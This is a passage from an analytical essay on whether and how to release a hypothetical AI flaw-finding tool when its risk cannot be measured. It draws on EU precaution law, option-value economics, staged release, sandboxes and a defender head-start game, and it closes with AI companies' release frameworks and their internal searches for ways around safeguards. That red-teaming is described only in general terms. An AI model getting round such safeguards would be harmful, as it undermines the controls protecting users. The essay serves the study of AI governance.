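They answer appeals to the benefits of AI by distinguishing cost-effectiveness, which means reaching a given level of safety as cheaply as possible, from weighing the costs of safety against its benefits. The Rio Declaration does refer only to cost-effective measures, but a state still has to decide how much safety to aim for, and finding the cheapest way to reach a target doesn't show that the target is right.

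The right to life may also count both for and against a ban. Druzin and colleagues cite a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect life, for instance by controlling outbreaks of disease. A ban that blocked such uses could endanger the lives it was meant to protect, so it might fail Steel's consistency requirement. Duties to assess systems, license dangerous work and supervise developers would meet that requirement more easily. The case law that Druzin and colleagues cite supports these duties best, and a state could fulfil them while still allowing many releases.

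## Whether withholding is itself proportionate

People who lose a useful technology because a government bans it or its maker withholds it can also object that the decision is disproportionate. Courts in many countries apply a three-part test to restrictions. A restriction must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well. And the burden it imposes must not be excessive in relation to the protection it gives.

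Keeping the flaw-finder from everyone would not be suitable if criminals already had an equivalent program, because it would protect nobody. Whether complete withholding is necessary depends on how the aim is stated. The hosted service is less restrictive, but it still leaves 200 units of expected harm if *p* is 5%, so someone who aims to prevent all of that harm can claim that only complete withholding is enough. The claim fails because complete withholding would also give up 700 units of benefit, and the expected harm would not reach 700 units unless *p* were 30%, six times the highest estimate. A restriction can therefore be disproportionate even when nobody can measure the danger.

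### The Commission's communication

The European Commission applied a similar test to precaution in a 2000 communication. Before officials invoke the precautionary principle, somebody has to identify a possible harm and scientists have to evaluate it as fully as the data allow. The Commission calls the decision whether to act "eminently political". Officials may decide to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

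If officials restrict a product, they must not aim at zero risk, which the Commission says rarely exists. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response and sometimes a disproportionate one. Officials should consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or safer substitutes. Whether these are enough depends largely on the level of protection officials choose. If they will accept 250 units of expected harm from the flaw-finder, the hosted service is sufficient at every estimate of *p*, but if they will accept only 50, a ban is the only option that meets the limit. The rule against aiming at zero risk still allows a limit of 50.

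The Commission also requires consistency, so when missing data prevent a full assessment, officials should take measures comparable to those taken in similar areas where the data are complete. A government that lets anyone buy a security scanner known to carry a 2% chance of a chain of failures would need a further reason to ban the flaw-finder, whose *p* may be higher or lower than 2%.

Officials must compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting, including non-economic ones, and must review the restriction as knowledge improves. The Commission sets no deadline for the review. It says that a provisional measure should last as long as the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society. That is reasonable if somebody is doing the research, but a ban can make research harder, and without research a provisional ban may become permanent by default.

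### The Pfizer judgment

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to feed four antibiotics to farm animals to make them grow faster. One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Doctors treated human infections with antibiotics of the same class. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to these drugs and that the resistance would pass to humans. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, analyses the lawsuits that followed.

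The evidence was mixed. A Danish laboratory had warned that resistance could spread in this way, but it acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use these drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk in Denmark, and said that nobody could fully assess the risk without quantitative evidence of how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee thought the study added nothing.

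Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. In 1999, while the case was pending, the court's president refused to suspend the ban. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he reasoned that the danger could not be ruled out and that its consequences would be very serious. The court set a stricter test in its final judgment of September 2002, holding that authorities may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", resting on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. But they may act without conclusive evidence that the risk is real, and before any harm occurs. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

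The Council's evidence fell between conjecture and proof. It included a plausible mechanism, experimental results and observations of resistance around the world, but no probability. The table compares this case with the flaw-finder's.

| Strength of evidence | Virginiamycin | Flaw-finder |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Any drug given to animals might harm people somehow | Any powerful tool might bring down a network |
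| Partial evidence | Studies indicate that resistance can pass from animals to humans | Engineers see a small chain of failures on an isolated network |
| Proof | Patients die of infections that became untreatable because of farm use | A released copy sets off the chain |

The court also required independent experts to assess the danger as thoroughly as they can, so that the authority can judge whether it exceeds what society will accept. Segnana explains that the authority may depart from the experts' opinion only if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific level. He approves of this division of labour because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should run.

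Pfizer is a good precedent for restricting a technology whose danger nobody can quantify, but it is limited because the court regarded antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible. The court also checked only for manifest errors, so it ruled that the ban was lawful without deciding whether it was wise. In *What Price Safety?*, Majone (2002) generally opposes the precautionary principle but accepts it where irreversible damage is imminent. The damage in Pfizer was not obviously imminent, so the court probably allowed more than Majone would.

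The costs of that ban were also easy to justify because they were mainly money lost by farmers and drug companies. The Commission holds that public health should have greater weight than economic considerations. That principle does not help decide whether to withhold the flaw-finder, which can both protect hospitals and endanger them.

A government must consider the harm a restriction could do, even when it has good scientific grounds for the restriction. The EU said a British ban on fishing for sandeels in the North Sea would do disproportionate harm to its fishing communities. According to LexisNexis' *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025), an arbitration tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but found a procedural breach of proportionality that England had to correct.

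### What withholding costs

Withholding a technology most directly deprives people of its benefits. Sometimes we can name these people, such as the maintainers of a hospital's software who have asked for the flaw-finding tool. Their losses are no greater than those of people we can't name, but a developer can more easily make an exception for them. Drug regulators do something similar when they let seriously ill patients take a medicine before approving it for sale.

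For open-weight AI models, the benefit forgone by withholding them is largely a guess. Özcan and colleagues say that few studies measure the models' economic effects, so they use estimates for other kinds of openness. One estimate is that open source contributes 65 to 95 billion euros a year to the EU's economy, and another is that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national income in the long run. We can't infer the loss from a particular restriction from either figure. Many users of a withheld model could use a hosted one instead, and they would lose only the difference in benefit between the two.

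Withholding a technology may also leave defenders without tools they need. The history of encryption provides some evidence. Until the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and limited the length of the keys in exported software, so foreign users had weaker protection than the software's makers could have given them. Many programs still supported the weak keys long after the government relaxed the rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using them. But encryption is mainly defensive, whereas the flaw-finder helps attackers too. The evidence on AI is thinner. Commey's estimates of how long defenders would have to wait for a substitute are assumptions, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report found the effect of AI on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear.

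Withholding also gives power to whoever keeps access. A company that offers the only hosted version of a tool can raise the price, change the terms or cut off a customer, but it can't do this to someone who has downloaded a copy. Some evidence suggests that people value this independence. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of models by the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The counts don't measure how useful these versions are. Openness still doesn't spread power evenly, because only a few firms can afford to train the largest models.

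Withholding a model also limits how well outsiders can check it. An auditor with the model's weights can look for faults that the developer missed or concealed. Protect AI, a security company, has helped to find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models by scanning them on the site where developers publish them. This suggests that outside inspection finds faults, but also that open models have many. Secrecy can also make the decision to withhold hard to check. Özcan and colleagues complain that when Anthropic flagged one of its models as a possible aid to weapons-makers, it did not disclose its specific tests and thresholds. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether the restriction was excessive or too weak.

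But outside checking doesn't always require publication. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank give approved researchers access to sensitive records under security rules, and a developer could do the same with a model.

### Permission by default

The transhumanist philosopher Max More opposed the precautionary principle with a "proactionary principle", which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that anyone proposing a restriction should assess the dangers by the available science instead of popular fears, and should count the restriction's direct burdens and the opportunities it would forgo. He favours measures proportionate to the probability and size of the effects.

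Most of this is compatible with the Commission's guidance, which also requires officials to consider the disadvantages of acting. The two differ when nobody knows the probability of harm. More's first principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict, the reverse of a precautionary rule that forbids whatever nobody can prove safe. An innovator could therefore release a new organism into the wild unless somebody showed that it was too dangerous. Nobody could show this in advance without something like a simulation of the whole biosphere, and the damage might be irreparable by the time the evidence arrived.

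Supporters of the principle argue that people seldom understood the most useful inventions when they were new. This is a reason to expect any estimate of benefits to leave something out. But people failed to foresee many harms too, so the historical record doesn't by itself favour release.

In AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks objects to what he sees as an emerging consensus among American companies to publish the weights of their weaker models and keep the strongest closed. He would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce with fewer drawbacks. Anyone who wants a restriction would need evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence.

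His strongest point is that closing the model to everyone may be unnecessary if defences other than the developer's own safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can repair vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. But a developer doesn't control these other defences and can't assume they will be ready. Closing the model is unnecessary only if they are in place, or will be before the harm occurs.

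Brooks also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Even if he was right then, nobody can apply the claim to later models without testing them. He is more lenient with his own prediction that restrictions will lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone depends on a few firms for essential technology. This outcome is plausible and its effects would be large, but nobody has measured its probability. If speculative harms don't justify restrictions, this one can't count for much against them.

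He also complains that liability rules and licences burden open developers more, because those developers cannot control copies of their models. The Commission's rule against discrimination only partly supports him. It forbids treating comparable situations differently, but it also forbids treating different situations alike, and the inability to withdraw a model is a relevant difference.

### Graded openness

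Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open as its developer shows that it is safer. Most models would remain freely available. If a model exceeds a defined danger threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. The developer would widen access if better safeguards allowed it. Public AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and tests.

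Tiered access fits the test for restrictions well because each tier is a less restrictive alternative to the one above it. But somebody has to check credentials, monitor use and pay for the computers, and small organisations without credentials may have to wait. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

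They also argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. That is too strong, since years of widespread use without disaster are some evidence that models of the same ability are safe, though much weaker evidence about more capable ones. Their better argument is that people who wait for clear evidence of harm may get it only after a dangerous model has been released and nobody can recall it.

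Özcan and colleagues conclude that a developer must not release a model if it can't do so safely. If "safely" means without serious risk, this conclusion leaves out the benefits of release and comes close to the zero-risk target that the Commission rejects. If it means with acceptable risk, the conclusion is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much risk the benefits can justify.

The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Brooks would accept a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and wants developers to document why they are releasing a model. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. They disagree mainly about models with inconclusive test results, which Brooks would release but Özcan and colleagues would restrict.

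### The burden of proof

This disagreement matters a great deal for the flaw-finder, because estimates of *p* lie on both sides of 4%, and neither the developer nor a regulator can show which side is right. The developer must therefore withhold the tool if she has to show that *p* is below 4%, but the regulator must permit it if he has to show that *p* is above 4%.

European law has no single rule on who bears the burden of proof for a product's safety. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but that producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that these are acceptably safe before selling them. Officials acting on the precautionary principle may also place the burden on producers of other products, but the Commission wants them to decide this case by case. The European Parliamentary Research Service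 (2015) reports that most experts do not think precaution requires reversing the burden of proof.

Thalidomide is the best-known argument for placing the burden of proof on the producer. In 1960 an American company applied to sell this sedative, which was already on the market in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing approval because she thought the evidence of safety inadequate. She had no proof that the drug harmed unborn children, but around 10,000 children were born with malformations it had caused, very few of them in the United States. If Kelsey had needed to prove the danger, the drug would have gone on sale there.

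We remember the refusal to approve thalidomide because it turned out to be right, so we can't judge from that case alone how strict drug approval should be. When a regulator delays a drug that works, some patients die who would have lived, and their families may never learn that the drug could have helped.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) accepts that drug developers bear the burden of proof but denies that this type of regulation suits large language models. It recommends regulating particular applications case by case. This has some appeal because a drug has a limited number of intended uses that researchers can test in trials, while a language model has indefinitely many. But criminals won't ask for approval, so regulating applications does little to stop them.

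Who should produce the evidence is a separate question from who should lose if it is inconclusive. Developers should usually produce it, because they have the technology and can test it most cheaply. The Commission also points out that companies with an economic interest in a product have a reason to pay for the research. This doesn't mean a developer should lose whenever doubt remains, since some doubt always will. Regulators should say beforehand what results would be good enough.

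The burden of proof can reasonably depend on the form of release. Open release of the flaw-finder is irreversible and could cause a loss of 20,000 units, so there is a good case for requiring the developer to show that *p* is low enough. The hosted service has a positive expected value at every estimate of *p*, so anyone who wants to forbid it too should have to explain what the estimates leave out.

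### Forgone benefits and inflicted harms

Behind the dispute about proof is a moral question about whether losing a benefit is as bad as suffering a harm of the same size. Let *w* be the weight of one unit of forgone benefit compared with one unit of inflicted harm. Releasing the flaw-finder openly is then proportionate, compared with no release, if

$$1{,}000w \geq 200+20{,}000p$$

With equal weights, *w* = 1 and the limit for *p* is 4%. Accepting the two-to-one requirement means giving forgone benefits less weight, because the requirement is the same as setting *w* at one half. That lowers the limit to 1.5%.

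An advocate of openness might answer that restrictions should meet the same requirement and prevent twice as much harm as the benefit they give up. Complete withholding would then be proportionate only if *p* were at least 9%. If *p* were between 1.5% and 9%, neither release nor withholding would pass, and a developer with no third option would act wrongly whatever she did. We can't apply the stricter ratio to both release and withholding, so we need a reason to apply it to one rather than the other.

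The usual reason is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. This distinction supports a company withholding its own tool more than a government banning it, because a ban stops a willing developer from helping willing users. A ban is more like preventing a rescue than failing to carry one out, so it needs a stronger justification. If we set *w* at three quarters for the government, purely for illustration, its limit is 2.75%. If *p* were known to be 2%, the company ought not to release the tool openly, but the government ought not to forbid the release.

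The kind of benefit matters too. If the flaw-finder saves patients by preventing attacks on hospitals, those who die without it lose as much as those who die because of it. Strongly preferring to avoid inflicting harm would then lead to more deaths overall. That preference is easier to defend when withholding the technology deprives people only of entertainment or convenience.

It also matters whether people already have the technology. Suppose hospitals have relied on the hosted service for two years and dismissed the engineers who used to look for flaws by hand. If the developer shuts the service down without warning, she may leave the hospitals worse off than if she had never offered it, in which case their losses are more than missed benefits.

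## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

A developer who can't tell today whether a technology is dangerous may be able to tell in six months. She can wait and decide later, instead of releasing it now or withholding it for good. Waiting can be the right choice even if releasing the technology now would, on average, do more good than harm.

### Option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a paper on preserving wild land, and Claude Henry reached similar results in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. Someone has to choose whether to develop a tract of land now or leave the decision until later. Nobody can undo the development. The future benefits of developing and of preserving the land are uncertain now, but will become known before the second decision. Let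 *D* be the later benefit of having developed the land and *N* the later benefit of having left it alone. The option value of waiting is

$$E[\max(D,N)]-\max(E[D],E[N])$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice she would have made without learning more. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more.

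Suppose the flaw-finder's *p* is 3%, so that releasing it openly now has an expected net value of 200 units. Suppose also that waiting six months costs 100 units, so that releasing a safe tool would then bring a net benefit of 700 instead of 800. If a perfect test is available by then, the developer releases the tool when it is safe and otherwise gets zero:

$$0.97\times700=679$$

If the test catches only half of the dangerous tools, there is still a 1.5% chance that she will release a dangerous one:

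$$0.97\times700+0.015\times(700-20{,}000)\approx390$$

If she learns nothing, she has only lost 100 units.

| Choice when *p* is 3% | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 200 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 679 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of the dangerous tools | about 390 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 100 |

The test doesn't have to be very good for waiting to be better than releasing now. If it never rejects a safe tool, it only needs to catch more than about 17% of dangerous ones. But false alarms can make waiting the worse choice. A test that caught half of the dangerous tools but rejected 30% of the safe ones would reduce the expected value of waiting to about 186 units, slightly less than that of releasing now.

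Someone who applies the two-to-one requirement would not release the tool now, because the requirement limits *p* to 1.5%. She also would not release it after it passed the test that catches half of the dangerous tools, because a pass lowers *p* only to about 1.52%.

### Waiting when nobody knows the probability

Waiting is especially useful when estimates of *p* vary as widely as they do for the flaw-finder. The table compares releasing the tool now with waiting for the perfect test.

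| *p* | Release now | Wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 798 | about 700 |
| 0.52% | about 696 | about 696 |
| 3% | 200 | 679 |
| 5% | −200 | 665 |

A developer choosing between release and permanent withholding has to know whether *p* is above 4%. To choose between release and waiting, she only has to know whether it is above about 0.5%. If she can't tell even that, she loses at most about 98 units by waiting unnecessarily, but as much as 865 by releasing too soon. This difference in possible losses is a better argument than maximin for withholding a technology with unmeasurable effects, because it doesn't assume the worst. But it supports withholding only for a time, and only if she has some reason to think the test will work.

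It also doesn't forbid every irreversible release. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in reply to a critic that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did. Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but one still has to compare the remaining value with what would be lost by waiting. If *p* were known to be 0.2%, releasing the flaw-finder now would be worth 760 units and waiting for the perfect test about 699, so the developer should release it even though she could never recall it.

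A delay also has no option value unless the developer can act on what she learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions to adopt AI, cites a warning that not every sequence of decisions contains a real option. For a real option to exist, the person deciding needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on her losses in the meantime, and a meaningful choice then. A company that has promised its investors a release in June, whatever the tests show, gains no more option value from waiting than if it learned nothing.

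### What a developer can take back

The argument applies most clearly to open weights, because a developer can't recall them once they are published. If she starts with a hosted service, she can still withdraw it or publish the weights later. Once she has published them, closing the service mainly inconveniences people who don't run their own copies.

Hosted access is only partly reversible. Withdrawing it doesn't undo attacks that criminals have already carried out or make them forget any flaws they found. Commey notes that controlled access can also lead to lasting losses, for instance through a break-in at the provider. A thief who copies the weights makes the release irreversible without the developer's consent. Commey's baseline sets such losses to zero, and he varies them separately. Zero seems too optimistic for a valuable model with determined enemies.

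Withholding isn't fully reversible either. The developer can release the flaw-finder next year, but that won't help a patient who dies this year because nobody found a flaw in her hospital's software. The 100 units lost by waiting in the example represent losses of this kind. If the loss were nearer 600, even a perfect test would not make the delay worthwhile.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Some of a technology's dangers do not become clearer while people wait to release it. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time its effects are apparent, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Testing a few early cars could have shown engineers that the brakes were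 poor, but no amount of testing would have shown them how cars would change the layout of cities.

Engineers can test in private whether the flaw-finder finds serious flaws, but they can't easily test how thousands of criminals and maintainers will respond once they all have it.

Economists use the term "dependent learning" for learning that comes only from carrying out a project. Fisher and Hanemann accept that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But they think uncertainty about environmental harm is usually different. Biologists, for example, can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without anyone cutting the forest down. They also ask how much development is needed to get the information, since a company may be able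 to learn what it needs from one well instead of fifty.

So even if only use can reveal a danger, that is a reason to use the technology on a limited scale rather than release it to everyone at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge himself did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. He favoured developing technologies in small steps, keeping them flexible and limiting the damage from mistakes, so that people could learn from them.

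Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two ways of learning in a mathematical model. A company expands a technology that may be good or bad for society and can't scale it back. Both expansion and the passage of time reveal something about the technology's effects. Some side effects may appear only after it has been in wide use for long enough. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is too eager to expand, either because it ignores some of the harm to others or because it takes an outsized share of the gains.

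The regulator's best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that can rise over time, depending on what the regulator has learned. This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows has probably learned bad news, and if even an overeager company prefers to hold back, society benefits from its caution too.

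That is a good reason to set an upper limit on the pace instead of prescribing an exact one. But the regulator in the model starts with a probability that the technology is good, and no such probability is available when an effect can't be measured. The regulator must also be able to enforce the limit, which it can do for a hosted service by restricting the number of users, but not for open weights.

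### Staged release and regulatory trials

A staged release, like that of GPT-2, lets a developer learn from limited use before she widens access. Suppose the flaw-finder's developer offers the hosted service during the six months of waiting. The service is worth three quarters as much as open release when the tool is safe, so it recovers 75 of the 100 units that waiting costs. Suppose also that every tool of the dangerous kind sets off its chain during the trial, when the damage is only 2,000 units. If there is no chain, she then publishes the tool:

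$$0.97\times775+0.03\times(75-2{,}000)\approx694$$

This is slightly better than keeping the tool private until a perfect test is ready, and much better than the 540 units she would expect from permanently offering only the hosted service.

However, a trial without an incident doesn't always justify the next step. If the trial would expose only half of the dangerous tools, six months without an incident lower *p* from 3% to about 1.5%. Open release is better than the hosted service for the remaining period only if *p* is below about 1%, so she should keep the tool hosted. The trial would have to expose roughly two thirds of dangerous tools to justify publication. Small trials are particularly likely to miss harms that depend on scale, which are the ones Collingridge worried about.

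Regulators run trials of their own, called regulatory sandboxes. A company tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's financial regulator made the term popular in 2016, and dozens of countries have since copied the idea. (This is a different use of "sandbox" from the isolated computers on which engineers test software.)

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a working paper from Lancaster University, gives sandboxes a theoretical basis. Under its innovation principle, regulators should take full account of what is lost when they wrongly stop a useful invention. The paper argues that weak forms of this principle and of the precautionary principle are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the harm from wrongly allowing an invention as well as from wrongly stopping one.

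The paper uses signal detection theory, which says how strong a warning has to be before someone should act on it. Let *L* be how many times more likely a test result is if the product is dangerous than if it is safe. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the regulator should stop the product if

$$L \geq \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of wrongly stopping it}}{\text{cost of wrongly allowing it}}$$

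Wrongly stopping the flaw-finder loses 800 units, and wrongly allowing it loses 19,200. When *p* is 3%, the regulator should stop it if the result is at least 1.35 times as likely for a dangerous tool as for a safe one. When *p* is 5%, this threshold falls to about 0.79, so he should stop it even if the result is mildly reassuring. When *p* is 0.01%, the threshold rises to about 417, so he should stop it only if the result is a very strong warning.

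If wrongly allowing a product is expected to do far more harm than wrongly stopping it, or the reverse, hardly any test result could change the decision, so the regulator should stop or allow the product immediately. When the expected harms are closer, the regulator should wait and monitor. A sandbox keeps more products in this middle range because it restricts the number of customers and the length of the trial, which limits the harm from wrongly allowing a product.

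Uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. A test that can't distinguish dangerous tools from safe ones always gives an *L* of 1, so the regulator gains nothing by waiting for its result. He should allow the flaw-finder at 3% and stop it at 5%.

The paper also argues that sandboxes may not suit general-purpose AI models. A regulator can estimate the cost of mistakes for a medical device with one intended use, but people can use a general-purpose model in indefinitely many ways, so nobody can list the mistakes in advance. The flaw-finder is more like the medical device. Even in such cases, according to the paper, opposing interest groups will dispute the costs that go into the formula.

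### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

The moratorium on recombinant DNA is a useful precedent because the scientists who proposed it said what would end it. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and combining bacterial DNA with DNA from tumour viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated.

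Seven months later, participants at the Asilomar conference still couldn't say how likely an accident was. They met the second condition better than the first. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, such as by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it supported. It relaxed them a few years later as evidence of safety accumulated.

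The case shows that a pause can end even if no one has measured the danger that prompted it. It doesn't show that the danger was large, or that the pause prevented an accident. Berg and his colleagues had advantages that a technology company may lack. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, their main funder could enforce the rules, and commercial competition was only beginning. One weakness of the process was that most of the people who judged whether it was safe to resume were scientists who wanted to.

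The flaw-finder's developer could set similar conditions. She might delay open release until tests bring *p* below 1.5%, or until the operators of the most important systems can isolate those systems from one another during an attack. She should also say who will do this work and when she will review the decision.

### Time to prepare

Waiting also gives time to isolate important systems, which reduces the damage if the developer releases the tool. This reason for waiting is separate from learning about the tool, because isolation doesn't change *p* or help her choose whether to release.

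Suppose again that *p* is 3% and that she learns nothing during the six months, but operators use the time to halve the damage that a chain of failures would cause. Waiting is then worth

$$700-0.03\times10{,}000=400$$

This is twice the value of releasing the tool now, although she is certain to release it either way. Cutting the damage by a sixth would be enough to offset the delay. But if *p* were only 0.1%, halving the damage would save 10 units, while the delay would lose 100. The value of waiting to prepare therefore still depends on some estimate of *p*, and on whether anyone really prepares.

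Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their speed limits also work when people can reduce a technology's dangers over time. A slow pace then gives people time both to learn about the technology and to build defences against it. They assume that wider use generally doesn't make harm easier to prevent, which favours preparing early.

However, preparing too early can waste effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but some of what researchers learn becomes obsolete as systems improve. Stronger systems may also make later research more productive, but developers who wait for them face the earlier dangers unprotected. If research is equally productive at every stage and never becomes obsolete, an early pause is best.

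### A head start for defenders

Computer security already has a practice of delaying publication to allow time to prepare. Researchers who discover a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and publish the details later, usually after 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason not to put it off.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models that find software flaws. It describes a game in which a laboratory first commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker compete over a few flaws. The laboratory can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for a fixed period before public release, or keep it from both throughout the game.

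The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and distribute it, and customers then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it, or work backwards from the defender's repair. Each round of the game represents a week, and a player's AI model determines the chance that each step succeeds in a given round. For a single flaw, ignoring the route through the repair, the estimates that Landolt and colleagues use imply these averages:

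| Player and AI model | Average time until ready |
|---|---|
| Defender with the new model, until the repair is distributed | about 10 weeks |
| Attacker with the new model | about 7 weeks |
| Attacker with the previous model | about 12 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and gain little when both sides' models improve together. The attacker tends to finish first when both sides have the new model, but the defender tends to finish first when only the defender has it. Withholding the model from both sides doesn't give the defender this advantage.

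They calibrate the game to the step from one of Anthropic's models to its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners first. With two flaws to compete over, the laboratory's best policy is a head start of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. This reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

These figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success from benchmark results and developers' reports, playing a panel of five invented experts that included a malware analyst and a compliance officer. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates by as much as the panel disagreed, a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the five experts may well share GPT-5.1's mistakes, in which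 case their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

The case for a head start is more reliable than the estimate of its length. The length falls from 24 rounds to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. It also depends on how much the laboratory loses by waiting. There are no public data on this, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which a head start of intermediate length was best. They say that the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

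Some of their simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Another exaggerates the harm, since the attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores his own costs. A more serious simplification is that the attacker can't steal the new model or get an equivalent from another company during the head start. Commey's model allows for this. If attackers obtained a substitute after eight weeks, the remaining sixteen weeks would mainly delay defenders who were not among the selected partners.

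Every flaw in the game also does the same fixed damage, so the game has no equivalent of the flaw-finder's chain of failures. Under the recommended policy, the model always becomes public when the head start ends. A developer who still couldn't put a useful limit on *p* after 24 weeks would have to decide again whether to make the tool public.

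## How AI developers decide on release when risk cannot be measured

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to release a system even though months of testing haven't put a useful limit on a danger. The largest AI companies have written rules for this decision. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since published such frameworks.

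### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

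OpenAI's staff then test the model and consult experts to judge whether it has reached a threshold. If it has reached High, the company must put safeguards in place before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If it has reached Critical, the company needs safeguards during development too. An internal committee reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

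Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, follows a similar order. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that estimates the danger left after safeguards. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it analyses that model separately. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision.

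Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Its September 2025 framework calls for a detailed safety review before the public launch of a model that has reached a critical level.

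All three companies start by testing what the model can do. Those tests alone can't determine how much harm its release will cause, because that also depends on how other people use it. The unmeasured part of the risk therefore affects the decision mainly at the last step, when somebody judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

Companies can measure some things about safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal for its own search for ways around its safeguards. The goal was to do at least as well as all the outsiders who had taken part in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. This result shows how thorough the company's search is compared with theirs, but not how likely a well-funded attacker is to find a weakness that both the company and the outsiders missed.

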